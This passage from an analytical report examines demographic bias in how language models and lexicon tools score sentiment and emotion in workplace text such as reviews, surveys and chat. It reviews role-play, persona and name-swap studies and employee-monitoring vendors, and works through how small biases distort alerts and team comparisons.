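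When the sentence named no group, the model chose the intended word in only 15.2% of scenarios, but it identified the word's broad family (love, joy, surprise, anger, sadness or fear) correctly in 87.1%. Many of its wrong choices were evidently near-synonyms of the intended word, since the sadness family alone has 37 words.

The model made different mistakes when the prompt named a group. It more often mistook sadness for anger when answering as a Black person, and other emotions for fear when answering as a woman with a low income. The table shows the accuracy Okawa and colleagues report for each case, which appears to be the share of the model's "anger" or "fear" answers that were right.

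| Viewpoint | Anger | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income white man | 80.7% | 57.2% |
| Low-income Black man | 76.2% | 53.0% |
| Low-income white woman | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Low-income Black woman | 75.3% | 46.2% |
| High-income Black woman | not given | 56.5% |

Race changed the figure for anger by about five points, while gender barely changed it. Gender affected the figure for fear more than race did, and a high income raised it by ten points for a Black woman. A test that varied only race would have missed most of these differences.

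Changing "man" to "woman" changed the word the model chose in 419 of the 2,700 scenarios, and changing a high income to a low one changed it in 707. Some changes would not affect a positive-or-negative score. Others look like stereotypes. For example, when answering as a physically disabled person, the model chose "frustration" in 26.5% of all cases.

The model may have learned some of these patterns from real differences in how people read emotion. Okawa and colleagues had 60 people label 135 of the scenarios. Black participants were more likely to mistake fear for anger, as the model was in that role, and women were more likely to mistake anger for fear. But only 16 of the participants were Black. Women were also more accurate than men overall, while the model was less accurate as a woman than as a man. An employer who has a model label comments "as a Black employee" therefore can't assume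 that the labels match those of Black annotators. The experiment also didn't involve anyone's actual feelings, because the right answer was the emotion GPT-4o had been told to write about.

Newer models still respond differently when told to play people of different races. AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026), in *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, told GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two other small models to pretend to be a person of a given age, race and gender, and showed them 600 news headlines. The models described their reaction on six scales, for example as calm, neutral or angry. Of 84 statistically significant differences between Black and white roles, 82 were more negative for the Black role, though this count doesn't measure how large the differences were. The pattern held even for headlines that had nothing to do with race. Reactions in female roles were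 also mostly more negative. An employer who used such a model to predict reactions to a policy could get a more negative prediction for Black staff, whatever the policy.

### Employee records in the prompt

Some assistants store facts about their users and add them to the model's standing instructions. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this affects how 15 models judge emotions. They used a test designed for people, with questions such as how Kevin is most likely to feel when he unexpectedly learns he will be promoted (the answer is joy). They dropped nine of the 42 questions because reviewers thought the answer could reasonably depend on a person's background. Then they added a profile of the user, who had no connection to Kevin. Each of the 30 profiles had an advantaged and a disadvantaged version, which differed in family background, social connections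 and money as well as demographics.

The profile significantly changed the accuracy of most of the models, usually for the worse, although it should have made no difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9% without a profile, 80.1% with an advantaged one and 77.4% with a disadvantaged one, so most of the drop came from having any profile at all. The gap between the two profiles was wider for DeepSeek-R1, which scored 81.6% with the advantaged one and 76.6% with the disadvantaged one. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, did better with either profile than with none.

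Because those profiles mixed many traits, the researchers made another 81 that varied only gender, age, religion and ethnicity. The direction of the effects differed between models. DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate for Christian users than for Muslim ones, while Qwen3 4B did much better with Muslim and non-binary profiles. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. In the wrong answers that Fang and colleagues examined, most of these models had included the profile in that reasoning.

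In an employer's tool, the record would describe the person who wrote the comment, and parts of it could help the model interpret the comment. For example, "Great, another Saturday" is easier to classify correctly with the writer's shift pattern. The writer's race seems unlikely to help, and these results suggest that even irrelevant details can lower accuracy.

### Names and pronouns in recent models

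Tests that change only the person in the text have found much smaller effects. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) made matched versions of 1,000 photograph captions, one about a man and one about a woman. Six models then chose which of 26 emotions the person probably felt. GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek and TinyLlama showed no significant gender difference on any emotion. GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7b and Llama 3.3 each showed a difference on one or two emotions, but not on anger or sadness.

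Herbert and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a significant gender bias for at least one emotion, but their figures give little support for that. They ran 155 tests, of which about eight would be significant by chance, and only four were. Their method could also have missed some bias because it compared totals, so if a model changed its answers for individual captions in opposite directions, the changes would cancel out.

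Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to workplace text in *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* They prepared short profiles of six employees at an AI start-up and swapped the names and pronouns, so that Dominic Reyes became Dominique Reyes. Fourteen models rated, from 1 to 7, how likeable and easy to get on with each person seemed. The average was 4.22 for the original profiles and 4.21 for the swapped ones.

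That comparison could not detect a steady preference for women, because the original and swapped sets were both half men and half women, and such a preference would have raised both averages equally. Mahmud and colleagues also ran a test without this problem, in which a profile of "Alex Wilson" appeared with different pronouns. The average rating was 5.39 with "he", 5.28 with "she" and 5.32 with "they", and the differences were not significant. But this test used a single profile and measured likeability rather than sentiment.

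*Generalizing Sports Feedback Generation by Watching Competitions and Reading Books* (2026) includes a small check on real feedback. The researchers rewrote 20 pieces of coaching feedback with male and with female pronouns, and GPT-4o gave both versions the same scores for how specific and how actionable they were. They suggest that more abstract ratings, such as sentiment, might be more open to bias.

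Törnberg's study, the broadest recent test for race, also covered names. The 19 models read short self-introductions that were identical except for the first name, then answered yes-or-no questions about the person. Eighteen models were more likely to call the person aggressive if the name was typically Black, but the gap averaged only 1.2 percentage points and was significant in just one model. The largest gap for Black names was in self-discipline, which the models attributed to them 6 points less often. Arab names made 18 models less likely to call the person angry, contrary to a common stereotype. These gaps are much smaller than the same models' gaps for AAE.

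No published test from 2026 appears to have swapped names or pronouns in real employee feedback and compared the sentiment scores. The results above suggest that the scores would differ little in recent models, but those results come from invented profiles, photo captions and questions about character.

### Comparisons with older methods

Language models could be biased and still improve on the software they replace. *From Lexicons to Large Language Models*, in *Information Systems Research*, compared GPT-4o with three older methods on texts about healthcare by people whose sex and race were on record. Each method predicted whether a text showed high anxiety, trust, numeracy (skill with numbers) and health literacy. The paper measures fairness as in the first section, by the ratio of two groups' rates of positive predictions, where 1 means equal rates.

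| Method | Average accuracy (50 = guessing) | Average distance from 1, by sex | Average distance from 1, by race | Numeracy ratio, non-white to white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC lexicon | 68 | 0.122 | 0.148 | 0.67 |
| Custom-built neural network | 71 | 0.079 | 0.172 | 0.65 |
| BERT, trained for the task | 79 | 0.086 | 0.146 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 0.048 | 0.090 | 0.71 |

GPT-4o's ratios were the closest to 1 on average, for both sex and race. Random labelling would also produce ratios near 1, but it can't explain GPT-4o's advantage, because GPT-4o was about as accurate as BERT. Despite this average, all four methods, including GPT-4o, rated non-white authors as highly numerate about 30% less often than white authors. As with the anxiety figures in the first section, the ratio can't show whether that gap is an error, so the study doesn't establish that GPT-4o's errors were more equal across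 groups.

The healthcare study's results don't contradict the role-play experiments. The study used the writers' race and sex to compare results, and nothing in its described method gives them to the model. A model can produce similar totals for texts by men and women and still answer "anger" when it plays a man and "sadness" when it plays a woman. Two of the experiments used versions of Mistral-7b. When the model played a role, its answers differed by gender on most emotions, but when it described the person in a caption, they differed on only one of 26, pleasure.

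GPT-4o-mini showed almost no gender difference on the captions, but it wrongly detected anger much more often in tweets written in African American English than in those written in standard English.

An employer can avoid two of the three routes by leaving demographic records and role-play out of the prompt. Names and pronouns are harder to leave out because they are part of the feedback.

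## Peer reviews, performance reviews and interviews as test data

Real reviews are harder to use as a test than matched sentences, because the people they describe have done different work. If women's reviews score lower than men's, the software could be biased, the reviewers could be prejudiced, or the women could have performed worse. Few researchers have had access to such reviews, and most of those researchers have studied gender rather than race.

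### Peer reviews at a technology company

*Gender Disparities in Tech* (Maurya, 2019) analysed peer reviews from a large technology company where employees assessed one another every six months. Each employee reviewed about five colleagues and could list up to three strengths and three weaknesses for each. The two rounds in 2016 produced 53,641 reviews.

The company had removed names from the data, so Maurya inferred each employee's gender from the pronouns in their reviews, classifying them as female if "she" and "her" outnumbered "he" and "him", and as male otherwise. A woman whose reviewers used no pronouns would count as a man, which would make any gender gap look smaller.

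Maurya scored each comment with VADER. Comments about women had slightly higher overall scores and slightly lower negative scores. Maurya calls this weak evidence. The differences appear only in graphs, without averages or a significance test, and the comparison doesn't adjust for department or seniority.

VADER has no values for "he" and "she", so the difference must come from the other words in the comments. The reviewers' gender may have influenced that wording. *Using Sentiment Analysis to Investigate Peer Feedback* (2025) found that female computer science students wrote more positive feedback on their classmates than male students did. If women at the company more often had female reviewers, that alone could raise the women's scores, and Maurya did not separate the reviewers by gender.

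VADER rarely gave a comment a score below zero, although nearly half of the comments in the dataset listed weaknesses. Maurya attributes this to reviewers mostly phrasing weaknesses as suggestions for improvement. An employer who used negative scores to find criticism would have missed most of it.

### Kinder words, lower ratings

Managers at the same company rated each employee from 1 to 6, and the rating affected promotions and bonuses. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly in 2014 or 2015, but they did in both rounds in 2016 (p = 0.010 and p = 0.0001). The data grew from 1,520 to 8,342 employees over that time, so the larger sample could explain part of the change.

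For the last round, Maurya used an ordered probit model. It assumes that each employee has a position on a continuous scale of performance, which thresholds divide into the six ratings:

position = xβ + ε

x stands for the employee's gender, department, seniority, region and number of direct reports, each β is a weight, and ε is a normally distributed error. Being male moved an employee up the scale by 0.08 standard deviations, which changed the probability of each rating as follows.

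| Rating | Change in probability for men, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.14 |
| 2 | −1.56 |
| 3 | −1.52 |
| 4 | +1.31 |
| 5 | +1.61 |
| 6 | +0.30 |

The figure for the top rating is small because very few people got a 6. Dividing 0.003 by 0.08 gives 0.0375, the height of the normal curve at the top threshold, which means about 1.5% of employees were above it. Men's chances of getting a 6 were therefore roughly a fifth better than women's. Maurya had no objective measure of anyone's work, so the gap could reflect real differences in performance.

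The comments and the ratings leaned in opposite directions. Colleagues wrote the comments and managers gave the ratings, so the two groups may have disagreed. Research on another set of reviews suggests a different explanation. In *Inside the Black Box of Organizational Life*, Correll, Weisshaar and colleagues (2020) checked managers' written reviews at a Fortune 500 technology company for 88 language features and compared these with the managers' ratings. Nittle's (2021) account of the study for Stanford's business school, *The Language of Gender Bias in Performance Reviews*, reports that managers hesitated to criticise women openly. They often softened criticism with light praise, then gave ratings lower than their words suggested.

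Software that counts words scores light praise as praise, even when it only cushions a criticism. In the invented comment "She is great with clients, but her reports still arrive late," VADER halves the value of "great" because it comes before "but", and scores none of the words that follow. The comment gets 1.55 / √(2.40 + 15) = 0.37, which is positive. "His reports still arrive late" makes the same complaint and scores zero. If managers cushion criticism of women with praise more often than criticism of men, women's higher scores will partly reflect that praise, and a personnel department that used the scores to check for bias would be falsely reassured.

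Correll and colleagues also found that managers were equally likely to describe men and women as having technical ability, but saw women as too aggressive and men as too soft. "Taking charge" was associated with the highest ratings for men but not for women.

In contrast, *Gender stereotypes, language and performance*, by Della Giusta, Jaworska and colleagues, found that "agentive" language in reviews, which presents someone as assertive and in control, benefited women more than men. Linguists marked this language for the study. A vendor that adjusted its scores to offset the pattern in one company could therefore worsen bias in another.

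The gender gap in ratings may also be small in most places. *Gender differences in performance and development potential and resulting impacts on promotions* (Kordsmeyer, 2026) reports that men received slightly higher ratings than women, but the differences were "small to negligible" and varied with the share of women in the department.

Maurya also compared the language about men and women using LIWC and a similar program, Receptiviti. Reviews of women contained more words about anxiety and the body and fewer about quantities, while reviews of men scored higher for ambition and independence. Maurya writes that reviewers thought women lacked social skills, but the data appear to show the reverse, because the coefficient for social skills has the same sign as the one for discipline, on which women scored higher. None of these differences was large enough to make gender easy to guess from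 the reviews.

### Counts from a company that sells review software

Textio's *Language Bias in Performance Feedback* (2022) covers more employers and includes race. Textio sells software for improving workplace feedback, so it has a commercial interest in showing that feedback is biased. Textio counted certain kinds of remarks in reviews of 25,876 people, of whom 13,007 worked at one large organisation, 2,857 at a mid-sized one and the rest at more than 250 others.

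Women received 3.8 remarks about their personality per 1,000 words and men 3.1, a difference of 22%. The count includes praise, so it doesn't show that women's reviews would get lower sentiment scores. The words "brilliant" and "genius" could affect the scores more directly because they are plainly positive. In the data from the 250 organisations, reviewers were 3.5 times as likely to use them for men as for women, and used them far more often for white and Asian people than for Black and Latino people.

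Textio's finding that women are 11 times as likely as men to report being called "abrasive" comes from a survey, not from these reviews. In the survey, 500 people picked from a list of 20 traits the ones they had most often heard about themselves at work, and 22% of women and 2% of men picked "abrasive". Textio argues in *Language Bias in Performance Feedback 2024* (2024) that people tend to remember feedback that fits stereotypes about them. If so, the survey can't show how often reviewers used the word.

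Textio's 2022 analysis doesn't adjust for job, seniority or performance, and Textio doesn't explain how it identified each kind of remark. One of the reported shares also seems inconsistent with the reported rates. Textio reports that women were 41% of the people but received 61% of all remarks that were about personality, exaggerated or impossible to act on. The rates for those three kinds add up to 11.8 per 1,000 words for women and 9.0 for men. If the amount of text per person were equal, women's share would be about 48%, and Textio reports only a small gender difference in the amount of text.

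The amount of text differed more by race. Black men received 68 words of feedback for every 100 that white women received. That could affect a VADER score even if the tone is identical, because VADER starts by adding up word values rather than averaging them. A review whose words add up to +6 scores 6 / √(36 + 15) = 0.84. A review that is 68% as long, with praise in the same proportion, adds up to 4.08 and scores 0.73.

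The Institute for Gender and the Economy's *Who gets feedback* describes research in which women were less likely than men to receive meaningful written evaluations, regardless of their supervisor's gender.

### Evaluations in hospitals and medical schools

Medical schools collect large numbers of written evaluations, and some researchers have compared their tone by race as well as gender. *Evaluation of bias and gender/racial concordance based on sentiment analysis* scored the sentiment of 2,037 evaluations of medical students on a scale from −1 to 1. The average score was 0.3 and did not differ significantly by the student's gender (p = 0.88), race (p = 0.64) or ethnicity (p = 0.06).

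The averages by race still do not rule out a gap. White supervisors' evaluations averaged 0.24 for African American students and 0.29 for white students. African American supervisors' evaluations averaged 0.19 and 0.27, and Asian supervisors' averaged 0.33 for both groups. A gap of 0.05 is about a quarter of the standard deviation and can easily go undetected if one of the groups is small.

The software also misread some of the evaluations. Only 41 had negative scores, and these contained phrases such as "Limited interaction", which describes how little the supervisor saw of the student, not how well the student did. If supervisors spend less time with students of one race, such software would give those students lower scores for the lack of contact.

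In *Assessing Group-level Gender Bias in Professional Evaluations*, Liu, Dubosh and colleagues (2022) studied end-of-shift feedback to medical students at several institutions. They found no evidence of gender bias in the group as a whole, though supervisors used more words about family and children in feedback to women.

The choice of program matters in this setting too. *Resident Operative Autonomy and Attending Verbal Feedback* scored spoken feedback to trainee surgeons with a classifier trained on film reviews. The word "predictable" is a complaint in a film review but may not be one when a surgeon describes a trainee's technique. *Increasing the ethnic diversity of senior leadership* scored comments by interview panels in England's National Health Service with TextBlob, which gives "You're black" a negative score. A panel that praised a candidate's work for a Black staff network could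 therefore lower the candidate's score. To guard against such mistakes, the researchers checked a random 10% of the results by hand and corrected any consistent pattern of errors.

### "Abrasive" and "direct"

Suppose Anna and Mark make the same number of sales and behave the same way in meetings, but their manager describes Anna as "abrasive" and Mark as "direct" in their reviews. Most readers would take "abrasive" as criticism and "direct" as mild praise, so a classifier that gives Mark's review a higher score is scoring the words correctly, but its scores also reproduce the manager's prejudice.

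The difference in that case is inherited from the text. The software adds a difference of its own if it gives the same words different scores for a man and a woman. To separate the two, the employer can swap the names and pronouns, so that Mark's review describes Anna and Anna's describes Mark, and score all four versions. These scores are invented:

| Wording | With "Mark" and "he" | With "Anna" and "she" |
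|---|---|---|
| "direct" | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| "abrasive" | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The manager's reviews, which call Mark "direct" and Anna "abrasive", score 0.60 and 0.10, a gap of 0.50. Changing only the name and pronouns from Mark's to Anna's lowers the score by 0.02 in the "direct" review and by 0.10 in the "abrasive" one, so the software contributes an average of 0.06 to the gap. Changing only the adjective from "direct" to "abrasive" lowers the score by 0.40 for Mark and 0.48 for Anna, an average of 0.44. The two averages add up to the full gap, of which the manager's wording accounts for 88%.

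The software in this example scores a review lower when it calls a woman "abrasive" than when it calls a man "abrasive". An employer who swapped names only in favourable reviews would hardly notice this difference. The test therefore needs unfavourable reviews as well as favourable ones, and reviews that managers originally wrote about women as well as men.

Researchers often use the same method on job applications. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives language models identical résumés under different names and asks how qualified the candidate is. *FAIRE* (2025) shows why a tester should compare two altered versions with each other, not with the original. GPT-4o's average scores across ten occupations were 4.13 for the original résumés, 4.21 with male names and 4.22 with female names. The male and female versions differed by about 0.01, but both scored about 0.09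 higher than the originals. A tester who compared only the female versions with the originals would have mistaken that increase for a preference for women.

The same table gives exactly the same male and female scores for GPT-4o-mini as for GPT-4o in all ten occupations. This is almost certainly a copying error, so the GPT-4o-mini figures are unreliable.

Swapping names and pronouns in a real review takes some care. "Her" becomes "him" in some sentences and "his" in others. A reference to maternity leave reveals gender even after every pronoun has changed, and the family words that Liu and colleagues found would also stay in the text. For race, a name is often the only thing to swap, and it is an imperfect signal of race.

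The test also misses some of the program's errors. Swapping a pronoun never changes a VADER score, so the test would class the whole gap between men's and women's reviews as inherited. But VADER could still cause part of the gap, for example by scoring softened criticism as praise or giving a shorter review a lower score. Those errors are the same in both versions of a review, so they cancel out. To find them, the employer would need people to label how favourable each review is, with names and pronouns hidden.

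### Equal work, unequal ratings

A difference in tone inherited from the reviews is not always prejudice, since Anna's review might be harsher than Mark's because she is harder to work with. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs to hold the quality of the work constant. *Analysis of narrative assessments of internal medicine resident performance* compared the tone of comments on trainee doctors while adjusting for their numerical ratings. This shows whether supervisors write differently about trainees they rate the same. But the rating and the comment come from the same evaluation, so if a supervisor marks a trainee down unfairly in both, adjusting for the rating removes the difference the researcher is looking for.

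Amer, Van Effenterre and colleagues studied coding interviews and found that women received lower ratings than men even after adjusting for an objective measure of the quality of their code. Giving the evaluators automated performance measures did not reduce the gap.

In a second experiment without video interaction, there was no gender gap, whether or not the evaluators knew who had written the code. In the live interviews, the gap widened with longer contact. Women apologised more, and interviewers were harsher and more condescending to them; both were associated with lower ratings. Deleting names from interviewers' notes before scoring the notes would therefore remove little of this bias, because it would already have affected the interviewers' judgements.

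For race, the evidence comparing workers who perform equally well comes from customer ratings. Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality* describes a study of 259,281 customer ratings at 25 restaurants of an American chain. The restaurants assigned customers to servers in rotation, so each server had a similar mix of customers. The researchers inferred race and gender from names and adjusted for speed of service, sales skills, experience, workload and other factors. Ratings were 0.6% lower for minority servers than for white servers, and 0.8% lower for women than for men.

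These gaps are small, but they can change a server's rank because most servers had similar ratings. The median was 8.75 out of 10, so a 0.8% gap is about 0.07 points, and a drop of 0.1 points moved a server from the 50th percentile to the 42nd. The study used numerical ratings, not comments. If customers' comments show the same gap, a program that scores them accurately will reproduce it.

### Interviews from a team contest

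All of this text is about people at work. The closest test of what people say themselves is Zhou and Srivastava's study of interviews with participants in a simulated team competition that lasted several days. The participants were not interviewed as employees, but they were discussing a shared task that involved colleagues and pressure to perform. The researchers scored the interviews with common lexicons, including AFINN and NRC.

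They found no evidence of measurement bias by race or ethnicity. Women's emotion scores were higher on average than men's and varied more. The abstract calls this bias, but the scores alone can't show whether the women expressed more emotion or the lexicons missed more of the men's. A similar program missed more of men's emotion in the hotel and restaurant reviews Thelwall studied.

Zhou and Srivastava also tested for predictive bias, which means that the same score predicts different outcomes for different groups. The usual test fits an equation such as

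outcome = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × woman + β₃ × score × woman

where "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, a given score predicts the same outcome for everyone. If β₂ is not zero, one group does better or worse than the other at the same score. If β₃ is not zero, the score is more strongly related to the outcome in one group.

Suppose an employer uses sentiment scores to predict who will resign within a year. Among unhappy employees with a score of −0.5, 20% of the men and 30% of the women resign. If the two groups are the same size, a single equation for both would predict a resignation rate of about 25%, which is too high for the men and too low for the women.

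A score can pass a test for predictive bias and still be unfair. In Kordsmeyer's study, performance ratings were related to promotions in much the same way for men and women, so they showed little sign of predictive bias. But if women's ratings were unfairly low and promotions followed the ratings, women would lose promotions and the ratings would still pass. The test is reliable only if the outcome is free of the prejudice it is meant to detect, and a manager's decision about promotion may not be.

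Zhou and Srivastava found no significant predictive bias by gender or by race and ethnicity, though they call the result for race and ethnicity "marginally significant". The abstract does not identify the outcome that the scores predicted. It also omits the number of participants, which heavily affects how reassuring these results are. The table shows the smallest differences that a study with two equal-sized groups would have an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 0.05 significance threshold.

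| People in each group | Gap in average scores, in standard deviations | Correlation between score and outcome in group B, if it is 0.50 in group A |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.79 | −0.29 |
| 50 | 0.56 | −0.03 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

If the scores predicted well for one group and not at all for the other, the study would still have about a one in five chance of missing the difference with 50 people in each group. With 100 in each group, it would usually miss a gap in average scores of a quarter of a standard deviation, which is the size of the gap between African American and white students in white supervisors' evaluations.

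Comparisons by race usually have less power than comparisons by gender because the groups are less equal in size. If a study had 80 white participants and 20 Black ones, the smallest gap in average scores that it could reliably detect would be 0.70 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 for 50 men and 50 women. In a study of that size, a marginally significant result for race would be a reason to collect more data, not evidence that the scores predict equally well for both groups.

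## From biased scores to workplace reports

An employer with 10,000 staff can't read everything they write, so software scores the text and managers see the scores as averages, charts and alerts. The effect of a small bias in the scores depends on how the report combines them.

### What Aware reads and reports

Aware, a company from Columbus, Ohio, sells software that analyses messages on Slack, Microsoft Teams, Zoom and similar platforms. Field reported in *How Walmart, Delta, Chevron and Starbucks are using AI to monitor employee messages* (CNBC, February 2024) that Aware held about 6.5 billion messages from more than 3 million employees. Mimecast, a security company, bought Aware later that year.

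The software gives every message two labels. The sentiment label is positive, neutral or negative, and the toxicity label is healthy, inappropriate, offensive or hate speech. "Inappropriate" includes off-colour jokes aimed at nobody. An employee's friendly swearing in African American English could therefore get the right sentiment label and still count as toxic.

Aware gives conflicting accounts of which messages it scores for sentiment. Mimecast's *Slack Sentiment Analysis*, which Aware first published, gives public channels as the source. But Aware's *Culture Measurement and Insight*, a sales presentation, lists private groups and direct messages too, and Aware's *Microsoft Teams Business Use Cases* includes sentiment among the labels for private chats. The difference is large, as Aware's *Risk Awareness Report* estimates that over 90% of messages are in private or restricted channels.

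Clients see the results through two tools. The analytics tool shows sentiment for groups of employees, without names. Jeff Schumann, Aware's chief executive at the time, told CNBC that a client might learn that staff over 40 in one region disliked a policy that everyone else liked. The eDiscovery tool, which is for investigations, can give a client an employee's name if a message breaks a rule the client has set, such as a ban on violent threats.

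Of the seven large customers in Field's article, only Delta Air Lines confirmed that it used Aware to track sentiment, as a way to gather feedback from employees and others. AstraZeneca said it used eDiscovery but did not use analytics to monitor sentiment or toxicity. Walmart, T-Mobile, Chevron, Starbucks and Nestlé did not reply to CNBC. Aware said the first four used its software for governance, risk and compliance, which made up about 80% of its business.

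Sentiment labels can also lead an investigator to an individual. Mimecast (2024) lists filters for negative sentiment and for individual users in a datasheet for Aware's Search & Discover, a tool still offered in January 2026. An investigator who combined them could pull up one employee's negative messages. Mimecast's *Secure your data with real-time employee listening* promotes sentiment analysis for "insider threat hunting", the search for employees who might leak data or do other harm. A message wrongly labeled negative could add to suspicion of the person who wrote it.

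### Surveys and chat in late 2026

Survey software works in much the same way. Microsoft's Viva Glint labels each comment positive, negative, neutral or mixed, and counts a mixed comment as half positive and half negative, according to *Use Viva Glint's Comments report*. If 100 comments include 40 positive, 30 negative, 10 neutral and 20 mixed ones, the chart shows 50 positive, 40 negative and 10 neutral. Managers can view comments by demographic group if their employer gives them access. In a preview of a newer version, Microsoft showed managers asking about demographic differences in plain language. Culture Amp, a competitor, lets employers turn off several AI features but not the sentiment labels, according to its *Our Approach to AI*.

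Vendors have also begun to track sentiment between surveys. *Culture Amp launches Enso AI for managers in Slack* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a product released in November 2026 that collects feedback continuously and compares teams with a large pool of other organisations. If a team's sentiment and its progress on a project start to diverge, the product sends follow-up questions and suggests actions. Managers can approve actions individually or in advance.

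Language models have also changed message analysis. Human Resources Director's *AI is learning to detect bullying bosses. Should you trust it?* (July 2026) reported that Smarsh and Global Relay were selling tools that use language models to search workplace messages for misconduct. Benjamin Granger, a psychologist at the survey company Qualtrics, said in Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026) that such models can show how strongly people feel about an issue and what they intend to do.

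Green (2026) points out in *Employee listening* that this software can detect a drop in a team's mood but not whether the workload, the manager or a reorganisation caused it. The apparent drop could also be a scoring error. Green interviewed Anna Tavis of New York University, who expects managers to come to meetings with something like a dashboard of their whole team.

### What vendors have published about bias

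Christopher To, who teaches human resource management at Rutgers University, told *Human Resources Director* that employers should ask vendors for false positive and false negative rates and check how the software performs across protected groups. The public documents of the main vendors discussed here don't give those figures for sentiment.

Aware reports that its model labelled 85.8% of 12,573 workplace messages correctly, compared with about 60% for models from Google and Microsoft. It gives no breakdown by race or gender, so the average could hide much lower accuracy for a minority group. For example, the average would still be 85.8% if accuracy were 87% on nine-tenths of the messages and 75% on the rest.

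The average may also be a poor measure of how well the model handles unhappy messages. In the same report, 1 in 28 workplace messages is positive, 1 in 71 is negative, and the other 95% are neutral. If the test messages had the same mix, a program that labelled everything neutral would have scored higher than Aware's model. Aware describes its training sample as "representative and unbiased", but a representative sample contains few messages from a small group, and annotators may still have misread those messages.

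Perceptyx (2026), whose software labels survey comments with sentiment and emotion, says it measures and reduces bias by replacing pronouns and rebalancing its training data, but it gives no results by group. Replacing pronouns may reduce bias based on who a comment mentions, but it doesn't help the software interpret different employees' writing. Culture Amp describes bias tests only for its coaching chatbot. Microsoft answers a question about bias in Glint's AI assistant by mentioning internal stress tests and checks for hate speech and misinformation.

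Microsoft is more open about the limits of a general sentiment service it sells to developers. Its *Transparency note for Sentiment Analysis* warns that the model may be less accurate on dialects that are rare in its training data, without estimating by how much. Because that data consists of product and service reviews, the model may also miss the praise in "Shafali was a strong leader". Microsoft advises customers to test the service on their own data and not to base bonuses automatically on its scores.

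The only results by race and gender in these vendors' documents are for a different kind of software. In 2024, Textio tested three models that flag personality remarks, discriminatory language and insults in feedback. It used about 200 examples for each model and changed the names and pronouns. Accuracy ranged from 71% to 78%, with no significant difference by gender or race. The test did not cover the feedback writer's dialect.

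Textio compared only overall accuracy, which can hide differences in the types of error a model makes. A model that should flag 100 of 200 remarks is 76% accurate whether it misses 24 and wrongly flags 24 others or misses 10 and wrongly flags 38. If the first result came from remarks with men's names and the second from remarks with women's names, feedback about women would be wrongly flagged 38 times, compared with 24 for men, but the accuracy comparison would show no difference.

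Published audits do exist for hiring software. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* includes one that compares the grades a tool gave job applicants of different races and genders, using applications from September 2025 to February 2026. The audit found no evidence of disparate impact.

### How a small bias affects alerts

An employer without a vendor's error rates can still work out what a bias of a given size would do. The example below is invented except for the bias of 0.03, which is the upper limit for average gaps in the 2018 test of 219 systems.

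Suppose comments by groups A and B both truly average 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.15 and a normal, bell-shaped distribution. The software scores group A correctly but takes 0.03 from every comment by group B. The employer sets an alert for any comment that scores below 0.40. The share of comments that trigger it is

share = Φ((0.40 − average score) / 0.15)

where Φ gives the proportion of a normal distribution below a certain point. For group A this is Φ(−1.33), or 9.1%. For group B, whose average score is 0.57, it is Φ(−1.13), or 12.9%. A bias of 3% of the scale has produced 41% more alerts. Out of 2,000 comments from each group, the software flags 182 from group A and 257 from group B. The extra 75 come from employees whose true scores are between 0.40 and 0.43.

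The effect depends on the cut-off.

| Alert below | Group A flagged | Group B flagged | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25.2% | 32.0% | 27% |
| 0.40 | 9.1% | 12.9% | 41% |
| 0.30 | 2.3% | 3.6% | 58% |
| 0.20 | 0.38% | 0.68% | 78% |

A stricter alert produces fewer false flags, but the relative gap between the groups grows because a normal distribution thins out quickly towards its ends. An employer who tries to be fair by setting a very low cut-off, so that only extreme comments lead to action, would therefore widen this gap.

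A bias of 0.01, which is closer to the usual race gap in the 2018 test, would raise the share flagged from 9.1% to 10.3%, an increase of about an eighth. The bias in real comments could be larger or smaller.

### Why more comments don't help

An analyst who notices the gap between 0.60 and 0.57 will probably check whether it could be chance. With 2,000 comments per group, the standard error of the gap is

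√(0.15² / 2,000 + 0.15² / 2,000) = 0.0047

The gap is 6.3 times as large. Chance alone would produce a gap that size less than once in a billion tries, so the analyst may wrongly report that group B is certainly less happy. The calculation shows only that the scores differ, and here the software caused the difference.

The next table shows what the analyst would typically find with smaller and larger samples. The true difference in feeling is zero in every row.

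| Comments per group | Standard error | Gap in standard errors | 95% confidence interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.030 | 1.0 | −0.029 to 0.089 |
| 200 | 0.015 | 2.0 | 0.001 to 0.059 |
| 2,000 | 0.0047 | 6.3 | 0.021 to 0.039 |
| 20,000 | 0.0015 | 20 | 0.027 to 0.033 |

Collecting more comments reduces random error but leaves the bias at 0.03. With 50 comments per group, the interval is wide enough to include the true difference, but with 20,000 it narrows around the biased estimate and excludes the true value. A large employer is therefore more likely than a small one to mistake the bias for a real difference.

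The formula treats every comment as independent. In workplace chat, the same people write many comments, so the real standard errors would be larger. That would make the analyst less certain, but it would not reduce the bias.

### What happens to a manager's score

Many reports compare teams and not demographic groups. Microsoft, for example, offers a heat map of survey results by team. In the invented example, the average score of a team whose members truly average 0.60 is

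team score = 0.60 − 0.03 × (share of comments from group B)

A team with 20% of its comments from group B scores 0.594, and a team with 80% scores 0.576. The second team's manager looks worse, although both teams feel the same. If the employer's other teams are all 20% group B and their average scores have a standard deviation of 0.02, the second team ranks at about the 18th percentile instead of the 50th.

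A change in the team's makeup can also shift the score, even if nobody's mood has changed. If the share of group B rises from 20% to 60%, the score falls by 0.012, so a manager who hires more people from group B would appear to be losing the team's goodwill. A change in the gender mix can create a similar false trend when software misses more of men's feelings than women's.

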